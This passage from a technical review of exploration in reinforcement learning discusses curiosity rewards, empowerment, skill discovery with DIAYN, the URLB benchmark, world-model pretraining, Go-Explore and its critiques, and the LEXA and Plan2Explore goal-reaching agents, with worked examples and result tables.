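| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.0003 | 1.062 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, agents trained only on curiosity did better than the agent trained only on the game score. In Seaquest, agents trained only on curiosity did about as well as acting at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning, training on the score alone was useless. Agents trained on one kind of curiosity alone earned a few points, and those trained on both curiosity and the score earned about 20 times as many. These results fit the explanation that curiosity works where designers have put points and novelty in the same places. They also suggest that curiosity is often more useful when added to an external reward than when used instead of one.

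### Empowerment and skill discovery

Input entropy and information gain were almost interchangeable in this study, with a correlation of 0.95. Empowerment was less closely related to either, because it concerns control more than information. Matusch and colleagues measured the control that agents actually exercised, but researchers more often define empowerment as the control available in a state:

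E(s) = max over p(a) of I(s′; a | s)

Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it depends on where the agent is, not on how it usually acts. In a world without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent in a maze might be able to wait or move in four directions. In the middle of an open room it has five possible next cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor it can only wait or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

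Looking several moves ahead gives a better picture of the agent's options, but given too many moves, the agent can reach almost every cell from anywhere, so all places look equally good. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid picking a single horizon by adding up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. They calculated this sum for every cell of a small grid, pre-trained agents to seek out cells with high values, then fine-tuned them to reach particular cells.

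Pre-training clearly sped up the simplest learning algorithms. It helped the more advanced DQN less and made no clear difference to PPO. Schneider and colleagues expect larger benefits in more complex environments, but estimating empowerment there takes a lot of computation, and they leave this to future work.

**Skill discovery** applies a similar idea to whole behaviours. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a well-known method. With four skills it works like this:

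1. Draw a number *w* from 1 to 4 at random and give it to the policy as an input for the whole episode.
2. Let the policy act.
3. Have a second network, the discriminator, guess *w* from the states the agent visits.
4. Reward the agent with log q(w | s) − log p(w), where q is the probability the discriminator gave to the correct number and p is the probability of drawing it, here 1/4.
5. Train the policy on this reward and the discriminator on the correct answers.

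At first the discriminator does no better than chance, so q is about 0.25 and the reward is about zero. If the agent learns to go to the north-east corner when given skill 3, and the discriminator assigns skill 3 a probability of 0.97 there, the reward is ln(0.97/0.25), or about 1.36. The agent ends up with four behaviours that lead to recognisably different states.

DIAYN is closer to an autotelic agent than the other methods in this section, because a skill number works somewhat like a goal encoding and the discriminator works like a test of success. But the behaviour each number produces is only determined during training, so someone who wants a simulated walker to run has to find out which skill, if any, does that. The reward also stops growing once the skills are easy to tell apart. Four skills that stop in four neighbouring cells of a maze can earn as much as four that cross it, so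 the reward may do little to encourage further exploration.

### Eight methods on the same robot tasks

By 2021 there were many such methods, but researchers had tested them with different learning algorithms on different tasks. URLB, the benchmark with 2 million reward-free steps followed by 100,000 steps on an external reward, put eight of them on an equal footing. Laskin and colleagues sorted these into three families:

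- **Knowledge-based** methods reward prediction error or uncertainty. The benchmark included ICM, RND and Disagreement, which rewards disagreement among several models.
- **Data-based** methods (APT and ProtoRL) reward the agent for reaching states far from others it has visited.
- **Competence-based** methods (DIAYN, APS and SMM) mostly learn skills.

Each agent received either direct measurements of its body, such as joint positions, or only camera images. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

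None of the methods came close to that on most tasks. The best reached between 40% and 70%. Agents that learned from direct measurements often gained little from pre-training, since agents that started from random weights did about as well as most of the pre-trained ones. Random weights did worse with images, which suggests that one important benefit of pre-training is learning to interpret images. Most methods still lost 20–50% of their performance when they learned from images.

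Competence-based methods lagged behind the other two families, and none had the best average score on any task. This might be partly due to the fine-tuning. Laskin and colleagues fine-tuned every method with the same simple procedure, and they suggest that agents with a repertoire of skills need a better one.

The most surprising result was that in 9 of 18 experiments, longer reward-free pre-training either brought no improvement or made the agent worse at learning the later task. Laskin and colleagues saw this as potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, since extra exploration is supposed to be easy to obtain.

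*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that could explain this. A curious agent leaves a place once it has become predictable. Later, its predictions there may get worse again as the network forgets, and the agent returns. Over training it may visit everywhere, but at any moment its policy covers only one region. Pratticò and colleagues sampled 50 episodes from single snapshots of several curiosity and skill methods in a small world of connected rooms, and often found the agent concentrated in one part. Fine-tuning starts from such a snapshot, so the result may depend on where the agent was in this cycle.

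Pratticò and colleagues instead train a single policy to spread its time evenly across states. In a simple grid, the policy minimises Σ d(x)², where d(x) is the share of time spent in state x, with later steps counting for less. An agent that divides its time equally among four states scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one that stays in a single state scores 1. After training, the final policy could cover the whole environment again with about a tenth of the samples needed to explore it from scratch. But they designed these small grids to provoke the failure, and have not shown that the same failure caused the results on URLB.

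### Keeping the world model

The eight methods in URLB passed on networks that had learned to maximise an intrinsic reward, which is of limited use once the reward changes. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, got much better results by pre-training a world model. What happens when a leg pushes against the floor doesn't depend on the reward, so a model of it remains valid for every later task. These were the overall scores from images after 100,000 steps on each task:

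| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Without a world model, no pre-training | 18% |
| With a world model (DreamerV2), no pre-training | 28% |
| Disagreement, without a world model | 39% |
| Plan2Explore, with a world model | 77% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' method | 94% |

Their experiments also showed which parts of a pre-trained agent are worth keeping. The world model gave by far the largest benefit. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, consistently hurt performance because it had learned to estimate the wrong reward. The exploring policy helped with walking tasks, where the agent gets a reward at almost every step, but hurt performance with the robot arm. There the reward is confined to a small area, which a policy that keeps moving to new places may miss. The final method therefore always keeps the model, discards the critic, and keeps the policy only for tasks with frequent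 rewards. It also plans by trying out sequences of actions in the world model before each move.

With the world model, longer pre-training improved results overall for all three families, so exploring for longer does not inevitably cause the damage that Laskin and colleagues had found. Curiosity accounts for only part of the high scores, though. On the robot arm, world models trained on random actions or on skills did better than those trained with knowledge-based or data-based curiosity.

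The 94% is on a scale set by the older agents in URLB, so it doesn't mean that curiosity can replace training on the task. Rajeswar and colleagues also report results for a DreamerV2 agent that trained on each task for 2 million frames. The pre-trained agent scored higher than this agent on three of the twelve tasks and lower on nine, with the largest gap in four-legged running (642 points against 904). The pre-trained agent's results are still impressive, given that it had one-twentieth as much practice with the external reward.

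Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the environment is almost identical during pre-training and testing. The later task changes what the agent should do, but its body and the floor stay the same, so a world model transfers easily. They therefore ran another test, adding delays, noise and changes to the robot's body after pre-training. The pre-trained agent kept an advantage over one trained from scratch for the same 100,000 frames. On the four-legged robot, at the easy and medium levels of disturbance, it even beat an agent trained from scratch for ten times as long. However, this test covered only disturbances to a familiar robot, not a new environment.

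### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards in one framework

The largest recent comparison supports the use of world models but shows how much the results depend on the environment. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards with DreamerV3, a successor to the agent that Rajeswar and colleagues used. They sorted the rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency, which correspond roughly to the three families in URLB. Each reward guided the agent's exploration, and the world model learned from the resulting data.

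On 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies from direct measurements, many of the agents, without any task-directed practice, matched one trained on the task itself. In Craftax Classic, a reimplementation of the survival game Crafter, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Making a stone pickaxe in this game requires finding several resources and using them in the right order, and the agent sees only images. Many entropy and competency rewards did no better there than random exploration. Keller and colleagues call the tests zero-shot because the exploration ignores the external reward. But a separate policy trains on predicted rewards inside the world model, so the tests are more permissive than the definition by Di Ventura and colleagues, which rules out substantial computation after the task is known.

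Curiosity methods performed best overall, while skill and empowerment methods again did badly with images. Both rely on estimates of how much information a skill or action carries about what follows, and Keller and colleagues suspect that these estimates become unreliable when the input is an image. Their world model also didn't take the current skill as an input, and they note that adding it might give skill methods an advantage.

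More elaborate curiosity rewards were often no better than simple ones. Plain prediction error, calculated on the world model's internal state, gave an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings, compared with 12.8% for ICM. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reported complex exploratory behaviour from a reward for reaching states with unpredictable futures, but its method gained only 0.8% in this framework. The small gain may be due more to the combination than to the method, since the world model already provides a good internal description of the environment and a second one may add little.

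One addition that did help, Never Give Up, multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. Agents pre-trained with it did best when they then trained in Craftax with the external reward. Keller and colleagues call this test few-shot adaptation, but it is a form of fine-tuning because the weights change. After 500,000 steps, the pre-trained agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

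Pre-training took 5 million steps, though, so for a single task the curious agent used 5.5 million steps in total to reach a level that ordinary training reached in 3.1 million.

Keller and colleagues also found that training inside the world model can be harmful. They trained a new task policy there for different lengths of time before running it in the real game. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 training updates improved the policy's first attempts but made it worse at learning from real experience afterwards. With 500,000 updates, the improvement in first attempts disappeared and later learning suffered even more. They suggest that the model predicted familiar situations accurately but unfamiliar ones poorly, and that the policy had become committed to the familiar ones.

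## Go-Explore, which returns to known states before exploring further

A curiosity reward fades as an agent gets used to a place, so a curious agent may leave an area half explored and have no incentive to go back. Go-Explore keeps a record of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced the algorithm and reported scores on that game far above those of earlier algorithms. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller account in *Nature*. Go-Explore mostly ignores the score when searching for new places but uses it at several other points, so its results are limited evidence about exploration without an external reward.

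### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues blame two problems for the failures of earlier exploration methods. The first, detachment, is losing track of a promising area. Lehman and colleagues illustrate it with an agent standing between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the equally novel east maze and explores all of it. By then its network may have forgotten how to reach the point where it stopped in the west maze. The path there is also no longer novel, so the agent gets no reward for retracing it. Letting the rewards grow back over time may not help, because the agent can become detached again.

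Derailment happens when an agent's random exploratory actions keep it from reaching the place it should explore. Suppose a distant room takes 100 precise actions to reach, any wrong action is fatal, and random exploration makes 5% of the agent's actions wrong. The agent will reach the room on 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives. Go-Explore avoids this compromise by exploring as little as possible on the way and a great deal after arriving.

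### The archive

Go-Explore's memory is an archive of cells, which are groups of similar states. For each cell, it stores a state and the best sequence of actions found so far for reaching it. The main Atari version repeats four steps:

1. Select a cell at random, favouring those that exploration has rarely visited.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before, so that the character tends to keep moving in one direction.
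4. Assign every screen along the way to a cell. Add any new cell to the archive. If the cell is already there, replace its stored trajectory when the new one has a higher score or is shorter.

This phase uses no neural network. Like the robots, Go-Explore keeps a memory of behaviours, but the robots altered a stored movement and reran it from the start, whereas Go-Explore continues from the end of a stored trajectory.

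The chance of selecting a cell is proportional to its weight:

W = 1 / √(C_seen + 1)

Here C_seen is the number of exploration rounds that have passed through the cell. If an archive has three cells, with counts of 99 for the starting point, 15 for a ladder and 3 for a ledge beyond it, their weights are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The algorithm then picks the starting point 12% of the time, the ladder 29% and the ledge 59%. The rule resembles a count-based novelty bonus, except that it determines where exploration begins and doesn't train anything.

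### From a game frame to a cell

If every distinct 160 × 210 pixel Atari screen were a cell, the archive would be enormous. The 2018 version shrank each frame to an 11 × 8 greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and treated frames that became identical as the same cell.

The version in *Nature* chooses the width, height and number of brightness levels itself, and keeps adjusting them as it discovers new screens. After shrinking the frame, it converts a pixel of brightness *p*, from 0 to 255, to ⌊d·p/255⌋, where *d* sets the number of levels. If *d* is 8, pixels of brightness 200 and 210 both become 6, while a pixel of brightness 100 becomes 3. The algorithm tries different settings on a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and keeps the one with the highest value of

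O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where *n* is the number of cells the setting produces, *T* is a target number, and *H* measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. A setting that produces four times as many cells as the target has a denominator of 2, which halves its value. Too many cells would make the archive unmanageable, and too few would merge places that are worth exploring separately.

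Researchers can also define cells by hand. For Pitfall, a jungle game with 255 rooms, Ecoffet and colleagues used the room number and the character's position. For Montezuma's Revenge they added the level and the keys the character holds. Small hand-written programs read all this from the screen.

### Turning a trajectory into a policy

This search produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way. The standard test prevents that with "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

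A second phase, called robustification, therefore trains a neural network to match the recording under these conditions. It uses a "backward" algorithm, in which the network starts near the end of a recorded trajectory and trains on the game score until it does at least as well as the recording. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until the network starts from the beginning of the game. Each network learned from ten recordings, each from a separate search.

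Many of the trained networks outscored the recordings they learned from. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the training phase is better at fine-tuning behaviour to score points, and that the network could follow the best of its ten recordings while still learning from the others.

### Scores on Atari and in a robot task

Ecoffet and colleagues ran both phases on 11 games that were known to be hard to explore or in which algorithms still scored below people. The final policies beat the average human score in all 11, and beat the best earlier result in all but Freeway, where both reached the maximum. These are five of the games:

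| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Best trajectory found | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |

The earlier results exclude algorithms tested without sticky actions, such as Agent57, which passed human level on the whole Atari benchmark at about the same time. Agent57 extends Never Give Up, the intrinsic reward that later did well in the comparison by Keller and colleagues, and combines it with the game score. Go-Explore scored higher on seven of the 11 games even though sticky actions made its test harder, but Agent57 did much better on Pitfall, with 18,756 points.

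With hand-made cells, Go-Explore's policies averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million, and 102,571 on Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000. Specifying which features of the screen matter multiplied the algorithm's score by about 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 on Pitfall.

In the robot task, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf out of four, two of which had latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO never received a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves within 20 million frames of search. After robustification, 198 of 200 runs produced a reliable policy.

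A third agent, trained with PPO and a bonus for rarely visited cells, used the same cells as Go-Explore and also found no reward, even after 2 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of its runs, and in every one the agent had discovered how to grip the object. But in 18 of them, it had gripped the object less than a tenth as often as it had merely touched it, although gripping earned a larger bonus. They take this as evidence of derailment, since the agent could find the grip but not get back to it. However, the comparison favors Go-Explore, which could load a saved state in which the robot was already holding the object, while the other agent had to grasp it again every time.

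### Returning with a learned policy

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that doesn't load saved states. This policy-based Go-Explore trains a goal-conditioned policy to travel back to the selected cell. Distant goals are hard for such policies, so the agent aims for one cell after another along the stored trajectory. It earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches and 3 for the last. Then it explores, taking random actions half of the time and otherwise giving its policy further cells as goals, including neighbouring cells it has never visited.

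This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, with hand-made cells and sticky actions throughout training. The agent discovered about four times as many cells when it explored with the policy as when it took random actions. The two methods were equally good at the start of training, so the difference came from skills the agent learned during training.

The policy-based version is the only one of these that practises goals as an autotelic agent does. The version that loads saved games chooses which state to return to but never has to learn how to reach it.

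### Where the external reward comes in

The game score or task reward has a different role at each stage:

| Stage | Use of the external reward | Other knowledge of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a cell | None | Hand-made rules in one version of Montezuma's Revenge |
| Random exploration | None | None |
| Updating the archive | Keeps the higher-scoring trajectory to a known cell | Whatever the designers put into the cells |
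| Robustification | Picks the highest-scoring trajectories and trains on the reward | None |
| Training the policy-based version | Adds the game reward, limited to between −2 and 2, to the reward for reaching cells | Hand-made cells |

The selection weight contains no score in any version. The exception in the table concerns the version of Montezuma's Revenge that has hand-made cells and loads saved games. There the weight is

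0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

where *l* is the cell's level, *L* is the highest level reached so far, and *h* is the number of horizontal neighbours already in the archive. The bonus *k* is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 otherwise. A cell one level behind the furthest gets a tenth of the weight, and a key can count for more than being completely unexplored. None of these quantities is the score, but they tell the algorithm what progress in the game looks like.

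Go-Explore adds a state that looks new to its archive even if the agent has lost points on the way. It uses the score only to choose which of two routes to the same cell to keep, but this can still affect what the agent discovers later. Two states in one cell may differ in ways that the shrunken image doesn't show, such as whether a door elsewhere is open, and the algorithm will explore only from the one with more points. In the first full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), finding a better trajectory also reset the cell's selection counts, so a higher score made the algorithm return to that cell sooner.

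Each of the robot's cells records the position of the gripper, whether the gripper is touching or grasping the object, the state of any door and latch, and whether the object is in the target shelf, which is the condition for reward. That last entry can't have guided the robot to its first success, because until then no cell in the archive recorded the object in the shelf. It does ensure that a success gets its own cell. The entry for grasping probably helped more. Whenever the robot gripped the object, this entry gave the algorithm a cell to return to, and a designer chose it knowing that the task required gripping.

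Go-Explore's search for new cells is close to exploration without an external reward, especially on Atari with automatically chosen cells. But the published scores come from a longer procedure that uses the reward to choose which trajectories to keep, which to learn from and how to improve on them. GEP-PG similarly explored first and then used the reward to learn. Running Go-Explore's search without using the reward to decide which trajectories the archive keeps would show how much that use of the reward contributes.

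### Go-Explore without any score

Two studies at a much smaller scale removed the external reward. In *First go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) treated Go-Explore as an IMGEP, the kind of goal exploration used with robots. Their agent chose rarely visited states as goals, earned a reward only for reaching the goal, and learned with hindsight relabelling. They compared agents that took random actions after reaching a goal, which they call post-exploration, with otherwise identical agents that stopped at the goal. Most earlier goal-exploring agents had explored only on the way to the goal.

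Yang and colleagues tested the agent zero-shot, switching exploration off and measuring how well it could reach every possible state, not just one target. Agents with post-exploration did better in all three grid worlds, even with their extra steps counted. After 200,000 steps in a world of four connected rooms, the agent without post-exploration had barely entered the room furthest from the start, while the agent with it had explored three rooms extensively and was moving into the fourth.

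Post-exploration also helped with a simulated robot arm and a U-shaped maze, but only in the middle of training. Early on, the agents rarely reached their goals, so they rarely got to explore from them. By the end, agents with and without post-exploration had seen the whole space. Yang and colleagues expect a more lasting advantage in environments with many bottlenecks, where an agent without it might never see everything.

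*When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022) reports that using earlier data to choose when and how long to post-explore may help further. Post-exploration also helped when the agent continued from where it was instead of restarting after each goal, so setting another goal does not replace exploring after arrival. PEG, which builds on this idea and is discussed again with LEXA, chooses goals based on what the agent can expect to discover by exploring from them.

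These experiments give cleaner evidence than the Atari scores do that returning to a known state before exploring helps an agent reach goals set by others. But the worlds were small, and the test goals were of the same kind as the training goals.

### Objections to the Atari results

The 2018 announcement was controversial. In a blog post the same day, Irpan (2018) objected to how the algorithm was tested and trained. The original results came from games whose only randomness was a delay of up to 30 steps at the start, while the record they were compared with had been set with sticky actions. Irpan was less concerned that the headline score of 2 million depended on hand-made cells, because shrunken images alone gave about 35,000 points, three times the previous record.

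Lehman and colleagues answered this point within weeks. They first tested the existing networks with sticky actions, and the average score without hand-made cells fell from 35,410 to 19,540. When they also added sticky actions to robustification, it recovered to 33,836. With hand-made cells, the average fell from 469,209 to 72,543, then recovered to 281,264. All these scores were far above the earlier record of 11,347.

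A more basic objection to loading saved states is that a robot in a real kitchen can't return to the moment before it dropped a cup. Irpan argued that people use games like Montezuma's Revenge to develop methods for other problems, and that methods which need saved states or a perfectly repeatable world are useless for several of those problems. Lehman and colleagues replied that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, and that if the final policy can cope with randomness, it doesn't matter whether the search faced any. They also proposed separate benchmarks, one with randomness only in testing and the other with randomness in training too. On Atari, loading saved games mainly saved time. Go-Explore solved the first level 45 times faster that way than by replaying the stored actions, but replaying also requires a game that unfolds the same way each time.

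Even if a simulator is available, searching without randomness can find the wrong solution. Irpan's example is an archery range with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a large one worth 50. The tiny target is the better choice in still air, but not in gusty wind. Robustification would still try to make recorded shots at the tiny target reliable in the wind, which may be impossible. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar case of a robot crossing a busy road. By saving its progress after every lucky step, Go-Explore could find a way straight through the traffic, and this shorter route would replace a safe one over a bridge.

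Ecoffet and colleagues report that this was not a major obstacle in their experiments, and that the policy-based version should avoid it, since a robot that has to repeat the crossing in different traffic will rarely succeed. That version also meets Irpan's main demand, because it trains with sticky actions and doesn't load saved states. But they tested it only with hand-made cells. On Atari, therefore, one version of the algorithm avoids saved states and another avoids hand-made cells, but neither avoids both.

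The quality of the cells matters even without hand-made features. In 2018, the algorithm reached 22 rooms of Pitfall using fixed 11 × 8 images but scored no points. Lehman and colleagues thought this was because it treated Pitfall's many identical-looking rooms as places it had already visited. In 2021, adjustable images raised the score to just above the human average.

### Learned cells and language models

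*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) discusses two later attempts, both from 2023, to do without hand-written rules. Latent Go-Explore learns a compressed description of states and returns to states in sparsely visited regions of it, so it needs no cells. Lu and colleagues object that it has to retrain this description periodically and could easily miss rare discoveries. HuGE asks people to compare pairs of possible goals and choose the better one to pursue.

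Lu and colleagues used a language model, mainly GPT-4, to pick the most promising state from a list of archived ones, choose the actions to try from there, and decide which resulting states are interesting enough to keep. The program still returns to a state by restoring it in the simulator.

They tested this on three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, such as putting one object next to another, and TextWorld is a set of text adventures that includes a cooking game. The agent solved all 100 Game of 24 problems within 150 operations. It was also the only method tested that found a coin hidden in a TextWorld maze. Other agents based on the same model failed, including Reflexion, which reviews its mistakes after each attempt.

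Lu and colleagues also replaced the model's decisions one at a time with random choices, or, in the case of the archive, with keeping everything. These are the success rates in percent:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Archive keeps everything | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
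| All three replaced | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

The last two columns are based on 25 runs each, with margins of up to 20 points, so small differences there mean little, but choosing sensible actions clearly contributed the most. Much of the improvement over classic Go-Explore therefore comes from the model's ability to do the task, and less from its judgement of what is interesting. The comparison also puts the classic algorithm at a disadvantage, because it was designed for millions or billions of steps and had only 250 in BabyAI.

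With the language model, Go-Explore relies more on an external goal. Classic Go-Explore selects cells without knowing what the game rewards, whereas this agent has a description of the task from the beginning. In BabyAI, the instruction is part of what it observes. The model is prompted for states "likely to lead to a solution or more novel states", and a state qualifies for the archive if it is new and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone. Lu and colleagues hope that such a model will also recognise valuable discoveries that nobody anticipated. We can't tell from their success rates whether it does, because every test had a stated goal and counted only whether the agent reached it.

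## LEXA, which trains one policy to explore and another to reach goals

Go-Explore, like many agents that practise their own goals, picks its next destination from places it has already been. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) argues that this limits such agents, because a goal drawn from past experience is somewhere familiar or only just beyond it. The paper's agent, LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), has two policies. The explorer looks for situations the agent has never seen, and the achiever practises reaching whatever the agent has found. After LEXA has trained without any external reward, a person shows it a picture of the result they want, and the achiever has to bring it about without further learning.

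### One world model for two policies

LEXA sees its surroundings only as camera images. Its world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the model state, and learns to predict the next model state from the current one and the action. This takes much less computation than predicting whole images, so the agent can imagine many sequences of actions in parallel. Training repeats four steps:

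1. Train the world model on the images and actions in memory.
2. Train the explorer inside the world model to seek out states that the model is unsure about.
3. Draw images from memory as goals, and train the achiever to reach them, again inside the world model.
4. Run the explorer for an episode in the environment itself, then run the achiever for an episode with a random stored image as its goal. Add both episodes to memory.

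In step 3, LEXA generates new attempts in its world model instead of reusing old ones through hindsight relabelling. The achiever still needs some practice in the environment, because the world model may be wrong about the routes the achiever takes.

### Ensemble disagreement

The explorer comes from Plan2Explore, an agent that Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Alongside the world model, the agent trains an ensemble of small networks that all predict the same thing, what comes next. They start from different random weights, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as data comes in. The explorer's reward is the variance of these predictions, averaged over their dimensions:

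r(s) = (1/N) Σₙ Varₖ[f(s, θₖ)]ₙ

Here f(s, θₖ) is the prediction of network *k*, and N is the number of dimensions in each prediction. This invented example has three networks and two dimensions:

| | Inside an unopened cupboard | On a familiar worktop |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.60) |
| Network 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.60, 0.61) |
| Network 3 | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.62, 0.62) |
| Variance in each dimension | 0.16 and 0.01 | 0.0004 and 0.0001 |
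| Reward | 0.085 | 0.00025 |

The cupboard earns 340 times as much as the worktop, so the explorer heads for the cupboard.

Disagreement also deals with the noisy television. The prediction error never goes away, but networks that have seen enough examples all make the same prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero. Sekar and colleagues relate this to the expected information gain,

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

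where *h* is the encoding of the next image and *w* stands for the unknown parameters of the correct model. The first term on the right is the agent's total uncertainty about what comes next, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the correct model. Each network in the ensemble assumes the same fixed amount of noise, which makes the second term constant. The agent can therefore maximise information gain, approximately, by going where the predictions are most spread out.

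Another advantage is that the agent can calculate disagreement for situations it has only imagined, so it can plan a route to somewhere new. It can't know its prediction error until it has seen the outcome. To see how much planning helps, Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with a version that could look only one step beyond its past experience. They then used each agent's data to train a simulated two-legged cheetah to run. It scored 784 with Plan2Explore's data and 9 with the one-step version's. On an easier task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the scores were 760 and 701.

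In these tests, the agent explored for 3.5 million steps before the researchers gave it a reward function. It then labelled its memory with rewards and trained a new policy inside the world model. Sekar and colleagues call this zero-shot because the agent takes no further steps in the environment, although the strict definition also rules out retraining. Plan2Explore averaged 564 points over 20 tasks, compared with 489 for a version driven by prediction error and 342 for random exploration. Dreamer, an agent of the same design that received the reward throughout training, averaged 695. Plan2Explore nearly matched Dreamer at two-legged walking (911 against 966) but fell far behind at four-legged walking (183 against 921).

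The benefit of exploring without a reward was clearer when one model was used for several tasks. Sekar and colleagues found that the data Dreamer had collected while learning to run forward was about as useful as data from random exploration for learning to run backward or flip over. Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these tasks.

### Two measures of distance to a goal

LEXA trains its achiever with a reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal image. Mendonca and colleagues tried two ways of measuring closeness.

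**Cosine distance** compares the current model state with the goal's. The reward is

r = Σᵢ s̄ᵢ ḡᵢ

where s̄ and ḡ are the two model states, each scaled to length 1. The reward is 1 when they point in the same direction, and it measures overall resemblance.

**Temporal distance** is an estimate of how many steps it takes to get from one image to another. LEXA trains a network to predict it using pairs of states from the achiever's imagined attempts. If two states are *k* steps apart, the network should output *k/H*, where *H* is the length of an imagined attempt. With an *H* of 15, states 3 steps apart have a distance of 0.2. In one training pair out of ten, the second state comes from a different attempt and gets the maximum distance of 1, which teaches the network about goals too far away to reach in one attempt. The reward is minus the estimated distance.

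Suppose the goal image shows a kitchen with the light on and the robot's arm on the left. In one situation, the arm is on the left but the light is off. In another, the light is on but the arm is on the right. The first is probably closer to the goal by cosine distance, because the arm takes up much more of the image than the switch. The second is closer by temporal distance, because the arm can swing back in a few steps, whereas turning on the light means going to the switch, flipping it and returning.

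### Results on goal images

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on a new benchmark of about 40 goal images. For a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, the images showed body poses such as lying down or balancing. The other images were for robot arms. One arm had to move blocks between bins, with every block ending up within 10 cm of its target. The other worked in a kitchen with a kettle, a microwave, cabinets and a light switch, and an attempt failed if it disturbed any object that should have stayed put. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the goal had been achieved at the last step:

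| Agent | Kitchen | Bins | Four-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal distance | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, cosine distance | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| DDL | 0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| SkewFit | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.01 |
| GCSL | 0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| DIAYN | 0 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 0.3 |

The better distance measure depends on what the robot has to change. In the pose tasks, the robot is the only thing in the scene, so cosine distance is a good guide to success, and the agent doesn't have to learn it. Temporal distance takes longer to learn and gives little weight to the robot's own position, because the robot can change that quickly. This helps in the kitchen, where the arm's position hardly matters, but hurts when the body's position is the whole goal. With cosine distance, an achiever in the kitchen gets most of its reward for putting the arm in the right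 place and may ignore the objects.

In the notation of Colas and colleagues, both versions of LEXA use the same goal encoding z_g and differ only in the success measure R_g. A goal image shows every detail of a scene, but the person who supplies it usually cares about only some of them, and the distance measure determines which details count. Mendonca and colleagues could predict which measure would suit each environment because they knew what the goals were about. An agent that must reach arbitrary goals lacks this information. Temporal distance seems the safer default, since a single agent trained with it on several of the environments made progress in all of them, while one trained with cosine distance made none in the kitchen. But on the walker's poses, using temporal distance would roughly halve the number of successes.

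### Good exploration data was not enough

The kitchen results show that how an agent learns from its discoveries can matter as much as what it discovers. DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, and GCSL both scored zero there, even though Mendonca and colleagues had let them use LEXA's explorer. GCSL, which learns by imitating whatever actions led to an image in the past, had trouble fitting the explorer's data, perhaps because the data was too varied. DIAYN tended to match the arm's position and leave the objects alone. LEXA itself succeeded only 6% of the time in the kitchen when it used cosine distance, although its explorer worked the same way.

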